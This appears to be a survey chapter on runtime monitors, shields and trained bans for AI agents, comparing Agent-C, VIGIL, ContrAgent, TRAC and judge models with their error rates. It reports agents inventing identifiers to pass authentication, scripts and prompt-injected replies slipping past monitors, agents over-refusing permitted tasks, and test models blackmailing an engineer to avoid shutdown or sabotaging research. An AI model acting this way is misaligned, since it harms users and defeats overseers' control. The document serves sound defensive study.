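| System | Test | Violations | Task success | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | 115 shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model | Compliant runs rose from 93% to 100% | Compliant and completed tasks rose from 77% to 80% | 480 seconds a task instead of 333 (measured with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B) |
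| VIGIL (Li and colleagues) | 152 recorded runs | Found 69 of 72 violating runs and flagged 8 of 80 harmless ones | Not measured | 0.27 seconds a run for the check, 4.38 including translation of the rules |
| ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues) | 280 customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct blocking of forbidden tasks rose from 32% to 98% | Fell from 91% to 90% on permitted tasks | 0.135 seconds a task |
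| AgenticRV (Ferrando) | 34 scripted tool requests | Unsafe requests carried out fell from 6 to 0 | All 28 safe requests went through | About 1 millisecond for a minimal workflow with a trivial monitor |

These figures for AgentSpec come from rival teams that ran it as a comparison. In tests by Kamath and colleagues with Qwen3-32B, 84 per cent of shop runs followed the rules when AgentSpec was used, against 38 per cent with no guardrail. Li and colleagues found that it detected 34 of their 72 violating runs. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for their tests themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on one measure, completing 39 per cent of airline tasks within the rules, against 36 per cent for Agent-C.

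Only the tests of Agent-C and ContrAgent show how a language model behaves after a block. VIGIL's main test used recorded runs, so it measured detection. Ferrando's main experiment used a script in place of a model. Each of its two monitors alone let two of the six unsafe requests through, but together they stopped all six.

ContrAgent's test also compared a shield with simpler methods. Putting the company's procedures in the prompt raised correct blocking to 94 per cent, but success on permitted tasks fell to 64 per cent because the agent refused too much. When a second language model judged each call, it blocked 98 per cent of forbidden tasks, but only 24 per cent of permitted tasks succeeded. With a weaker agent, the prompt's blocking rate fell to 45 per cent, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98 per cent because its verdicts do not depend on the agent's model.

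### What 100 per cent conformance means

Agent-C achieved 100 per cent conformance with every model in every test, including 34 scenarios in which a simulated customer tried to make the agent break the rules. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29 per cent of the hostile shop scenarios. This is a real improvement, but the 100 per cent result follows almost directly from the design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace has obeyed the encoded rules so far, any call that Agent-C allows keeps it compliant. The tests therefore confirm that the software works, but they do not show how well the encoded rules match the policy.

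τ-bench is a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. The shop's written policy forbids the agent from inventing information or giving subjective recommendations. Agent-C checks only tool calls, so an agent could make up a delivery date in conversation and still count as fully compliant.

Some of the predicates also check less than the policy requires. The shop requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes an order. Agent-C treats this condition as met if the agent has called a tool named "action_confirmed", which only records that the customer agreed. An agent that misread the customer's answer, or never asked, could call the tool anyway. Ferrando's design and the consent register used by Kahani and colleagues both rule this out by requiring evidence from outside the model.

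The refund rule has a similar gap. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula printed in the paper accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the refund tool or another rule would have to do so.

A compliance figure also depends on which rules an evaluator includes. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to check recorded runs from a later version of τ-bench against 37 rules that a program could check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They counted a task as reliable only if the agent completed it without a violation in all four attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero in all three areas tested. In almost every successful run, it had broken a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule,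 the scores rose to 59, 26 and 19 per cent. If a company reports one percentage for all its rules, readers can't tell whether the breaches were serious or trivial.

The 98 per cent for ContrAgent should also be read cautiously, because its rules came from the same structured procedures that the benchmark used to define permitted and forbidden tasks, and few company policies are so clearly structured. Xiao and colleagues applied the rules to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by many different models and detected only 75 per cent. Correcting the most influential predicate barely changed this result, and they attribute the undetected runs to rules missing from the library.

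### Whether agents recover from a block

Blocking unsafe actions is of limited use if the agent then fails at its task or finds another unsafe route. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) tested two fairly small models on the shop and airline tasks from τ-bench. The safety system intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely. Many had invented user identifiers to get past authentication. After a block, the agents recovered at most 21 per cent of the time, and almost never in the complex shop tasks.

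Kamath and colleagues got much better results on the same two groups of tasks. Adding Agent-C to Qwen3-8B, also a small model, raised compliant completion of shop tasks from 11 per cent to 42 per cent, so model size does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Agent-C makes the model try again immediately, and that its authentication rule requires a successful lookup that matches the owner of the order. An invented identifier would normally fail that test.

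Dantas and colleagues warn that Sah's finding rests on a single study. Results for Agent-C and ContrAgent suggest that a large loss of task success is avoidable, at least when the agent can finish the task without breaking a rule. ContrAgent still reduced success on healthcare tasks from 90 to 83 per cent, because the agent did not use its chance to retry after being told why an action was blocked.

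### One rule and five events

Suppose Dana's employer adopts the rule that data from a voice recording may not reach the personnel system without a recorded exemption. For every item x and recording r, the formula is:

□ (Save(x, personnel) ∧ From(x, r) → ◆Exempt(r))

If an item comes from a recording, the assistant may save it in the personnel system only after somebody has logged an exemption for that recording. The shield labels each item with the recordings it came from.

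| Event | Label on the item | Exemption for R17 on record? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant fetches recording R17. | R17 | No | Allow |
| 2. The assistant writes summary S. | R17 | No | Allow |
| 3. The assistant saves S in the ticket system. | R17 | No | Allow |
| 4. The shield queries the exemptions register, which has no entry for R17. | – | No | Allow |
| 5. The assistant tries to save S in the personnel system. | R17 | No | Block |

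If the register had contained an exemption for R17 at event 4, the shield would have allowed event 5.

The shield can evaluate all three predicates without interpreting the summary. It looks up "Exempt" in the register rather than relying on the assistant. Someone in the company still has to decide whether a medical or safety reason justifies an exemption, but they make and record that decision before the run.

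The exemption must also be for the right recording. Ferrando tested this with an agent that needed approval to report on each incident. When the monitor didn't check which incident an approval was for, it allowed a report on one incident using the approval for another. On the support line, an exemption for recording R17 must not allow a summary of R18.

The label is the hardest part to get right. Some systems follow data by looking for the same value in a later call, which works for an account number or a file name. But a summary shares no such value with the audio, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not track information after a model has rewritten it. Labelling everything the model writes after it receives the recording is safe but blocks too much. If the assistant then drafts next month's rota in the same conversation, the rota also carries the label R17 and cannot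 enter the personnel system. Using a fresh conversation for each task reduces this problem, as long as nothing unlabelled passes between conversations.

The rule is a proxy control, stricter than the legal ban in some cases and looser in others. It would block a summary that mentioned only the disputed invoice. It would also let the assistant save "Dana sounded resentful" in the ticket system at event 3, where her supervisor might read it.

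### Why every path must pass the shield

Blocking event 5 achieves little if the summary can reach the personnel system some other way. The assistant might email it to a personnel officer, save it in a shared folder that the personnel system imports overnight, or pass it to another agent whose tools have no shield.

Ferrando proves that a shield keeps every completed effect within a safety rule under four conditions:

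- Every effect passes through an installed checkpoint.
- The system checks and carries out one action at a time, so that the checkpoint knows what has actually happened.
- The checkpoint rejects every action that would break the rule.
- If the checkpoint rejects an action or fails, the action does not take place.

A company can break any of these conditions without changing the rule. If two processes run at once, somebody may withdraw an exemption after the shield has checked it but before the assistant saves the summary. If the exemptions register takes more than ten seconds to respond, a shield that allows actions by default after that time will let the assistant save the summary.

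Scripts are particularly hard to monitor because a single tool call can start a program that performs many actions. VIGIL missed a violation when an agent ran a script that was supposed to make a secure archive. The script created an unencrypted file and deleted the original without the integrity check that the rules required. VIGIL received one event, the command to run the script, and no record of the steps inside it.

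The company doesn't have to find every path the assistant could use if it puts the control at the destination. If only the shield has the password for writing to the personnel system, an unapproved script or a second agent cannot save anything there. The overnight import has its own password, so it needs the same control. An auditor can test this by labelling a harmless summary as coming from a recording and trying to get it into the personnel system by each route.

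An agent can also break a rule without making a tool call. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on recorded attacks that hid instructions in an email or web page to misdirect an agent. In 82 per cent of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, and some of these attacks worked entirely through the agent's written reply. On the support line, Dana's supervisor could ask the assistant how she had sounded. To control this, the company has to treat the reply as another event. It can then withhold every reply that carries a recording's label, or have a person or a model judge what each reply means.

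## How reliable is a check that depends on what a text means?

Deciding whether a reply describes how Dana sounded requires judging what the reply means, and many of the conditions in both bans require the same kind of judgment. A company can use a model judge to check every message for these conditions, but model judges make mistakes, and those mistakes carry over to any monitor that relies on their answers.

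### A judge for each message and a monitor for the conversation

Suppose the phone company adopts the rule that once a customer has declined offers, its chatbot makes no more of them:

□ (Decline → □ ¬Offer)

Both predicates depend on what a message means. Customers can decline in many ways, and "people in your position often feel happier on the larger plan" is an offer even though it mentions no price. The company could give a model the whole conversation and ask whether the chatbot broke the rule. Alternatively, in a *hybrid* design, the model only decides which predicates are true of each message, and a formal monitor checks whether those labels show that the rule was broken.

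*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents a hybrid called TRAC. After each event, its monitor rewrites the rule into what the rest of the conversation must still satisfy, a technique known as *progression*. For example, "always p" becomes "p now, and always p from here on".

| Event | Judge's label | What the rest must satisfy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer asks about a bill. | None | □ (Decline → □ ¬Offer) | Undecided |
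| 2. She wants the bill corrected and no new plan. | Decline | □ ¬Offer | Undecided |
| 3. The chatbot corrects the bill. | None | □ ¬Offer | Undecided |
| 4. The chatbot praises the larger plan. | Offer | False | Broken |

TRAC also records which events changed the formula, here events 2 and 4, so a reviewer can check those two messages instead of rereading the conversation.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's definite verdicts are correct if the judge never assigns a wrong predicate and never omits a relevant one. If the judge does make errors, the theorem guarantees nothing, and a single error can have lasting effects. If the judge misses the refusal at event 2, the formula does not change, so the monitor accepts event 4 and every later offer, even though the judge correctly labels event 4 as an offer. If the judge instead mistakes a question about roaming charges for a refusal,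 the monitor treats the next legitimate offer as a breach.

The basic version of TRAC then reports "broken" forever. Another version resets after each definite verdict to count repeated violations. But the reset erases the customer's refusal, as with the approvals in Ferrando's example, so a second unwanted offer would pass.

Other hybrids divide the work similarly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which labels the messages in a conversation and checks rules about earlier events. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) splits each policy clause into parts about where data may go, the order in which things must happen, and what a text means, and checks each part separately.

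### What the monitor adds

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on logs from three simulated environments, in which AI agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal, or carried out a science experiment. The agents had rules to follow, such as delivering package 3 before package 2, and sometimes broke them. The auditing methods had to find every violation:

- A model judged the whole log against the rules in English.
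- A model did the same after receiving examples of compliance and violation.
- A model received the examples and the correct labels for every step.
- TRAC used a model to label each step and a monitor to apply the rules.

TRAC performed best, and even with a small labelling model it matched or beat the largest models judging alone. Giving those models the correct labels did not reliably help, so their main difficulty was keeping track of events over time, which the monitor handles in TRAC.

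A second experiment isolated this difficulty with artificial logs of random events, such as "a red oval alongside a deer". The models had to say whether event A occurred and event B came later. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell when the rule allowed many alternative sequences. Adding more rules or more details per step had similar effects. Neither more precise wording nor adding the formula reliably helped.

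The test design somewhat favours the hybrid. The correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels, so the test could not detect a formula that misstated the English rule. The auditing models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. A newer model might do better, or might write a short program to check the order of events, which would amount to building a monitor.

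The predicates were also fairly simple. Whether an agent has used a knife, for example, is much easier to judge than whether a message puts unfair pressure on someone. Most models labelled 98 or 99 per cent of the predicates correctly in the cooking and science environments, but only 77 to 79 per cent in the truck environment. The smallest model was about as accurate there as the largest, so a company cannot assume that a bigger judge will solve a labelling problem.

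TRAC can also intervene before a violation. It simulates the agent's next three steps several times and counts how often they break a rule. If the risk is too high, it can choose the best of five new answers, remind the agent of the rule, or switch to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss of task performance. No single method was best everywhere, so a company would have to test them on its own system.

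### Checking many written rules at once

A company may have hundreds of rules, and asking a large model about each one after every message is slow. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller judge model, the VFM. It processes the conversation once and then answers each question about it separately, so adding a rule cannot change its answer about another. Each answer gives probabilities for "yes", "no" and "not applicable". On one graphics processor, the VFM answered 1,000 questions about a conversation of roughly 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in 1.8 seconds.

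The VFM does not track rules over time, but it could supply the labels for TRAC. Pitis and colleagues limit the VFM to questions that an informed person could answer from the conversation alone. They exclude purely subjective judgments and outcomes that appear only over long periods, so the VFM does not cover most of what the manipulation ban requires beyond the technique itself.

The VFM was trained on about 394,000 examples, all labelled by other models, and then fine-tuned for each test. One test used synthetic conversations and questions about legal duties, including the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. The VFM answered 88.8 per cent correctly, against 83.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was at a disadvantage because it was not given information about when each duty applied, whereas the VFM could learn this from its training examples. Without fine-tuning, the VFM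 scored only 68 per cent, so a company would probably need labelled examples of its own rules.

DynaBench is a benchmark for *policy classifiers*, models that read a written policy and decide whether a conversation complies with it. It has 543 conversations, with an average of about 14 rules each and a maximum of 92. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations found. A perfect score is 1.

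| Classifier | Form of the rules | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, a specialised classifier | Original | 0.731 |
| VFM, 4 billion parameters | Yes-or-no questions | 0.885 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Original | 0.922 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Yes-or-no questions | 0.807 |
| VFM picks three rules, then Gemma 4 judges them | Questions, then original | 0.946 |

The wording of the rules made a large difference. GPT-5.4 had turned "Never use emojis" into "Did the agent use emojis?" and split compound rules into several questions. When Pitis and colleagues gave an earlier version of the VFM a single question per rule, its score fell from 0.850 to 0.727. Gemma did worse with the split questions because it became less likely to report violations. A company that rewords its policy or changes its judge therefore has to retest the combination.

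The most realistic test used 50 real calls in which an assistant checked insurance benefits. The questions concerned procedure, such as whether the assistant had asked for a reference number. The VFM let through a larger share of violations on these calls than in any of the other tests:

| Test | Share of violations that the VFM passed as compliant |
|---|---|
| DynaBench conversations | 5.1% |
| Synthetic conversations, familiar regulations | 5.6% |
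| Synthetic conversations in new fields, partly under new regulations | 11.1% |
| Real insurance calls | 19.4% |

Pitis and colleagues conclude that the VFM is suited to monitoring and referring cases onward, but not to enforcing rules on its own. Neither their tests nor the TRAC tests covered the bans in Article 5.

### What small error rates add up to

Even a judge far better than this can be hard to use when violations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a violation. The judge detects 95 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean conversations. For a million conversations, the expected numbers are:

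| | Conversations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. If the judge controls a shield, the company interrupts 9,999 harmless conversations to stop 95 harmful ones. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless conversations. Accuracy is misleading here because a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent for this judge.

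Errors also accumulate over a long conversation. If a judge checks every turn and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless turns, the chance that a clean conversation of 40 turns gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18 per cent. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely. A judge that takes a customer's dry humour for distress in one turn will probably do so again. In the extreme case, where the judge flags either every turn of a clean conversation or none, only 0.5 per cent of clean conversations get a flag. Correlated errors therefore reduce the number of clean conversations flagged, but the false flags fall repeatedly on the same people. That would be unfair if, for instance, those people shared a dialect that the judge misunderstood.

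Rules with several conditions have the opposite problem, because the monitor finds a violation only if the judge detects every condition. If it detects each of four conditions 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it detects all four in

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or about 66 per cent of violations. If the judge always misses the four conditions in the same cases, the figure rises to 90 per cent. If it never misses two in the same case, the figure falls to 60 per cent. Correlation between the conditions can also increase false alarms, since one misunderstanding may make several conditions look true in a clean conversation.

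In the rule about Dana's personnel file, only two of the four conditions need a judge. If the monitor always gets the other two right, the detection rate rises from 66 to 81 per cent, assuming that errors on different conditions are independent.

### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

A company might send every alarm to a second judge. If that judge had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 genuine alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. But if it repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain.

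Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above about 2.6.

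The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of a panel of independent judges.

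*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect when models compared pairs of answers. Ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families, prompt styles or training runs did not remove the shared errors. A company that reports unanimous agreement among its judges should therefore also report how often unanimous panels are wrong on human-labelled cases.

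### When people disagree about the answer

All these error rates depend on the assumption that each case has a correct answer. In Kohli's data, the 100 annotators were sometimes unanimous and sometimes split almost evenly between the three answers. If 52 annotators say "yes" and 48 say "no", calling a judge wrong for answering "no" means little. Kohli sampled equal numbers of cases with low, medium and high disagreement, which partly explains why the judges' accuracy seems low.

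People also disagree about whether legal conditions are met. In the study by Pitis and colleagues, three co-authors independently answered 75 questions from the synthetic test of legal duties. When they could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", pairs of annotators agreed on 65 to 73 per cent of the questions. Combining "no" and "not applicable" raised agreement to 88 to 92 per cent. The model that had written the test's labels agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

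Much of the disagreement was about whether a duty applied. In 12 of the 18 cases where the model differed from most annotators, people had answered "not applicable" and the model "no". The annotators had not received the conditions that trigger each duty. When they answered 35 disputed questions again with those conditions, they mostly agreed with one another. However, all three annotators still rejected the test's label for 5 of the original 75 questions. This was a small study by people who knew the project, but it suggests that some apparent disputes over meaning come from missing contextual facts, which a company can supply.

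Supplying facts will not settle every case. Reviewers who know that Dana is an employee and that the model heard her voice may still disagree about whether "her answers grew short" attributes an emotion to her. Whatever the judge decides, it will disagree with some of them, and training it on the majority view does not make that view legally correct. The company can write down how its reviewers should treat such phrases and measure the judge against that guidance. It should report the disputed cases separately, because readers cannot see them in a single accuracy figure.

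### Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Most judges can give a confidence score with each answer. A judge is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. These scores can be badly misleading. On the real insurance calls, the VFM gave a confidence of at least 90 per cent for most of the violations it passed as compliant. Kohli also cites earlier research that found judges poorly calibrated on cases where people disagree.

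A company can instead use labelled conversations to choose the threshold at which its monitor raises an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* with *conformal risk control*, a statistical method for keeping an error rate below a chosen limit. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below the threshold. Because they count false alarms per conversation, the limit already allows for false alarms that accumulate over many turns.

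Suppose the phone company has 199 clean conversations and will accept false alarms on 5 per cent of clean conversations. It chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05

where n is the number of clean conversations and k is the number that trigger an alarm. With n = 199, the threshold may trigger at most nine alarms. The expected false alarm rate on new conversations is then no more than 5 per cent, averaged over the sets of 199 conversations that the company might have drawn.

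This guarantee requires the labelled and new conversations to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order makes no difference. The assumption can fail if the company updates its chatbot, gains a different group of customers, or faces people who try to avoid detection. The guarantee also requires correct labels, so disagreement among reviewers weakens it.

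A monitor with a low false alarm rate may still detect little. In the tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the method kept false alarms within the limit, but detection depended on the quality of the scores. The detection rate was close to 100 per cent with a classifier trained for the particular dataset, and below 80 per cent with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on those conversations the method detected 32 per cent of harmful cases, while a more complex method called e-valuator detected 54 per cent. The simpler method raised its alarms earlier, after about 26 per cent of the conversation on average, compared with 55 per cent for e-valuator. Early alarms matter for a shield because a shield cannot withdraw messages that a customer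 has already received.

E-valuator comes from Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, who tested it on whether agents would complete their tasks correctly. It estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. Its limit on false alarms covers the whole run, however long. To obtain the limit with confidence 1 − δ, a company needs at least

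n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

successful runs, where α is the permitted false alarm rate. For a 5 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence, that is 59 runs. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, it is 2,995. With fewer runs, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm, which satisfies the guarantee but detects nothing. Even at 0.1 per cent, a million conversations with 100 violations would produce up to about 1,000 false alarms.

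The same method can limit missed violations, but only if the labelled runs contain violations. Limiting misses to 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires at least 29 violations. If violations occur once in 10,000 conversations, the company would have to read about 290,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 29. It could write artificial violations instead, but these would probably not be exchangeable with real ones.

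The average error rate can also stay within its limit while the rate for one kind of case is high. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore sets separate thresholds for fields that play different roles in a tool call. A company could similarly set one limit for summaries that go to the ticket system and a stricter one for those that go to personnel, if it has enough labelled examples of each.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) suggests that regulators may require companies to combine statistical confidence measures with formal monitors, but the two do not automatically work together. *SoK* points out that simple logics about the past cannot count, so they cannot express a limit on the false alarm rate over a rolling period. Checking whether a threshold still works therefore requires a more expressive language or a separate program.

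### Undecided verdicts and human review

A judge can decline to answer some questions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a method that withholds a model's answer when the answer's reliability score is below a threshold. The method chooses the threshold so that, at a set confidence level, the average error among the remaining answers stays below a limit. This guarantee also assumes that the labelled examples and new cases come from the same distribution. If the score is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, the method may have to withhold nearly every answer.

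The monitor can treat a withheld answer as "unknown", as the audit algorithm by Garg and colleagues does. If the judge withholds an answer on whether a summary attributes an emotion to Dana, the shield needs to hold the summary for a reviewer only when the rule's other three conditions are true.

Later events may settle an "undecided" verdict on an unfinished run, but they usually will not settle one caused by an ambiguous sentence. The VFM's "not applicable" creates a similar problem because it covers both rules that do not apply and questions that cannot be answered from the conversation. A company can ignore the rules that do not apply, but may need to refer the unanswered questions to a person. Pitis and colleagues suggest asking separately whether each rule applies.

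Sending uncertain cases for review works only if the judge is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. On DynaBench, sending the least certain quarter of conversations to Gemma raised the F1 score from 0.893 to 0.928. On the insurance calls, the VFM's uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. Without review, the VFM flagged at least one violation in 84.7 per cent of the calls that contained any. Having people review the 30 per cent of calls with the least certain answers raised this only to 87.4 per cent. Versions of the VFM from three separate training runs all missed the same 4 of the 37 violating calls, so comparing their answers would not have found those either.

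To find every violating call, people would have had to review the 34 per cent of calls in which the VFM flagged nothing. That was feasible only because most of the calls contained a violation. If only one conversation in 10,000 contained a violation, almost all conversations would have no flag, and people would have to review them all.

A company can also choose which cases a person reviews based on their possible consequences. If the support-line assistant writes 2,000 summaries a day and tries to save 15 of them in personnel files, a person can read all 15 first, however confident the judge is about each one.

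## Can a ban be trained into a model, and can the training be checked?

Reviewers have less to read if the assistant rarely writes "Dana sounded resentful". Developers try to achieve this through training, which adjusts a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A trained ban applies wherever the model runs, without a separate program. But nobody can take the ban out of the weights and test it on its own.

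### How developers train a prohibition

In *refusal training*, a developer collects requests that the model should turn down, writes good refusals, and adjusts the weights to make such refusals more likely. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is often another model, trained on people's preferences or given a written rule. It lowers the score of a bad answer but does not block it, as a shield would.

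Training of this kind raises the average score over the training requests, so a rare violation has little influence. Suppose one call in 10,000 is likely to elicit a remark from the assistant about an employee's mood, and each remark lowers that call's score by 10 points. Even if the assistant makes the remark on every such call, its average score falls by only 0.001 points. Developers can add more calls likely to elicit violations to the training data, but only of kinds they have thought of.

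Some developers now publish the rules they train their models towards. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. The document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec.

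A model can also learn to reason about a written rule before it answers. OpenAI described one such method, *deliberative alignment*, in 2024:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, discards poor examples.
3. The developer removes the rules from the requests and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
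4. In reinforcement learning, a grader that has the rules scores the model's answers but does not receive its reasoning.

### Absolute rules and rules to weigh

Anthropic's constitution contains a short list of *hard constraints*, which forbid Claude from acts such as helping to make biological weapons, whatever the instructions or arguments. These constraints cannot conflict, because Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. The constitution leaves most other matters to Claude's judgment.

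The constitution is strict about manipulation, though it does not list it as a hard constraint. Claude should not use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency", and may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. A company that deploys Claude may not instruct it to manipulate users against their interests. The constitution's practical test is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

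The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, from rules that no developer or user can override to defaults that either can change. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI wrote that the assistant must never "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and gave psychological manipulation as one form of steering. In a separate principle, OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

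Unlike the legal ban, neither company's rule requires significant harm. For example, the Commission's lawful stop-smoking chatbot would break Anthropic's rule. A model that followed the constitution perfectly would therefore avoid a good deal of conduct that the law permits.

Absolute rules and rules that require a model to weigh several considerations need different audits. One clear counterexample proves that a model has broken an absolute rule. For the other kind, the auditor must judge whether the model weighed the considerations reasonably, and two auditors may disagree about the same answer.

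### What training adds to a filter

A trained model can respond to context that a filter cannot use. When the widow asks the phone company for a contract, a well-trained model can offer condolences and still recommend the €15 plan. It can also learn the difference between "Dana said she resented the new rota" and "Dana sounded resentful" without a list of phrases.

Askell and colleagues also worry that a model may generalise badly from a rigid rule. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this was not in the person's interest, Claude might learn to protect itself at the user's expense in other situations too.

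A filter is easier to audit than a trained ban. It has a version number and a defined input, and an engineer can run it on 10,000 labelled sentences, replace it, or restore last month's version. Nobody can do this with a trained ban, because the weights that carry it also produce the rest of the model's behaviour. Further training for an unrelated purpose may weaken the ban, so the auditor has to retest the whole model after each update. Trained bans also have no equivalent of the proofs for shields. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI treats safety training as one layer of protection among several, including tests of behaviour and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

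### How far training carries over

A company may use a model in situations its developer never included in training, so a trained ban is useful only if it carries over to those situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of several ways to achieve this.

Their main tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent with access to company email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The test records whether the agent blackmails him. Two others offer it chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average. Kutasov and colleagues then trained copies of it on different data:

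| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that discuss the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

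Examples of good behaviour had little effect when the answers gave no good reasons for it. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas but used about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the assistant in it only talked to users and never had to act. In the last step of producing that data, a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

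Training on data that resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did better. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. This can happen in commercial models too. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came after Anthropic had changed its methods.

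Another method was to train a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, before teaching it to converse. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to harmful chat requests also made them better training material, even though the model never needed the tools.

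Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on documents about a specification can change what it learns from later examples. Two models given the same fine-tuning ended up with different values because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications. An auditor who inspected only the fine-tuning examples could not have predicted the difference.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one company's models and mostly from three dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests do not detect, and they do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other training rewards cheating. Blackmail is also a blatant offence, and the experiments did not test whether a model stops subtler ones, such as exploiting a customer's grief to sell a phone contract or commenting on employees' moods.

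Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, in which some methods generalized well and others hardly at all. A developer cannot tell whether a method has generalized from tests that resemble the training data.

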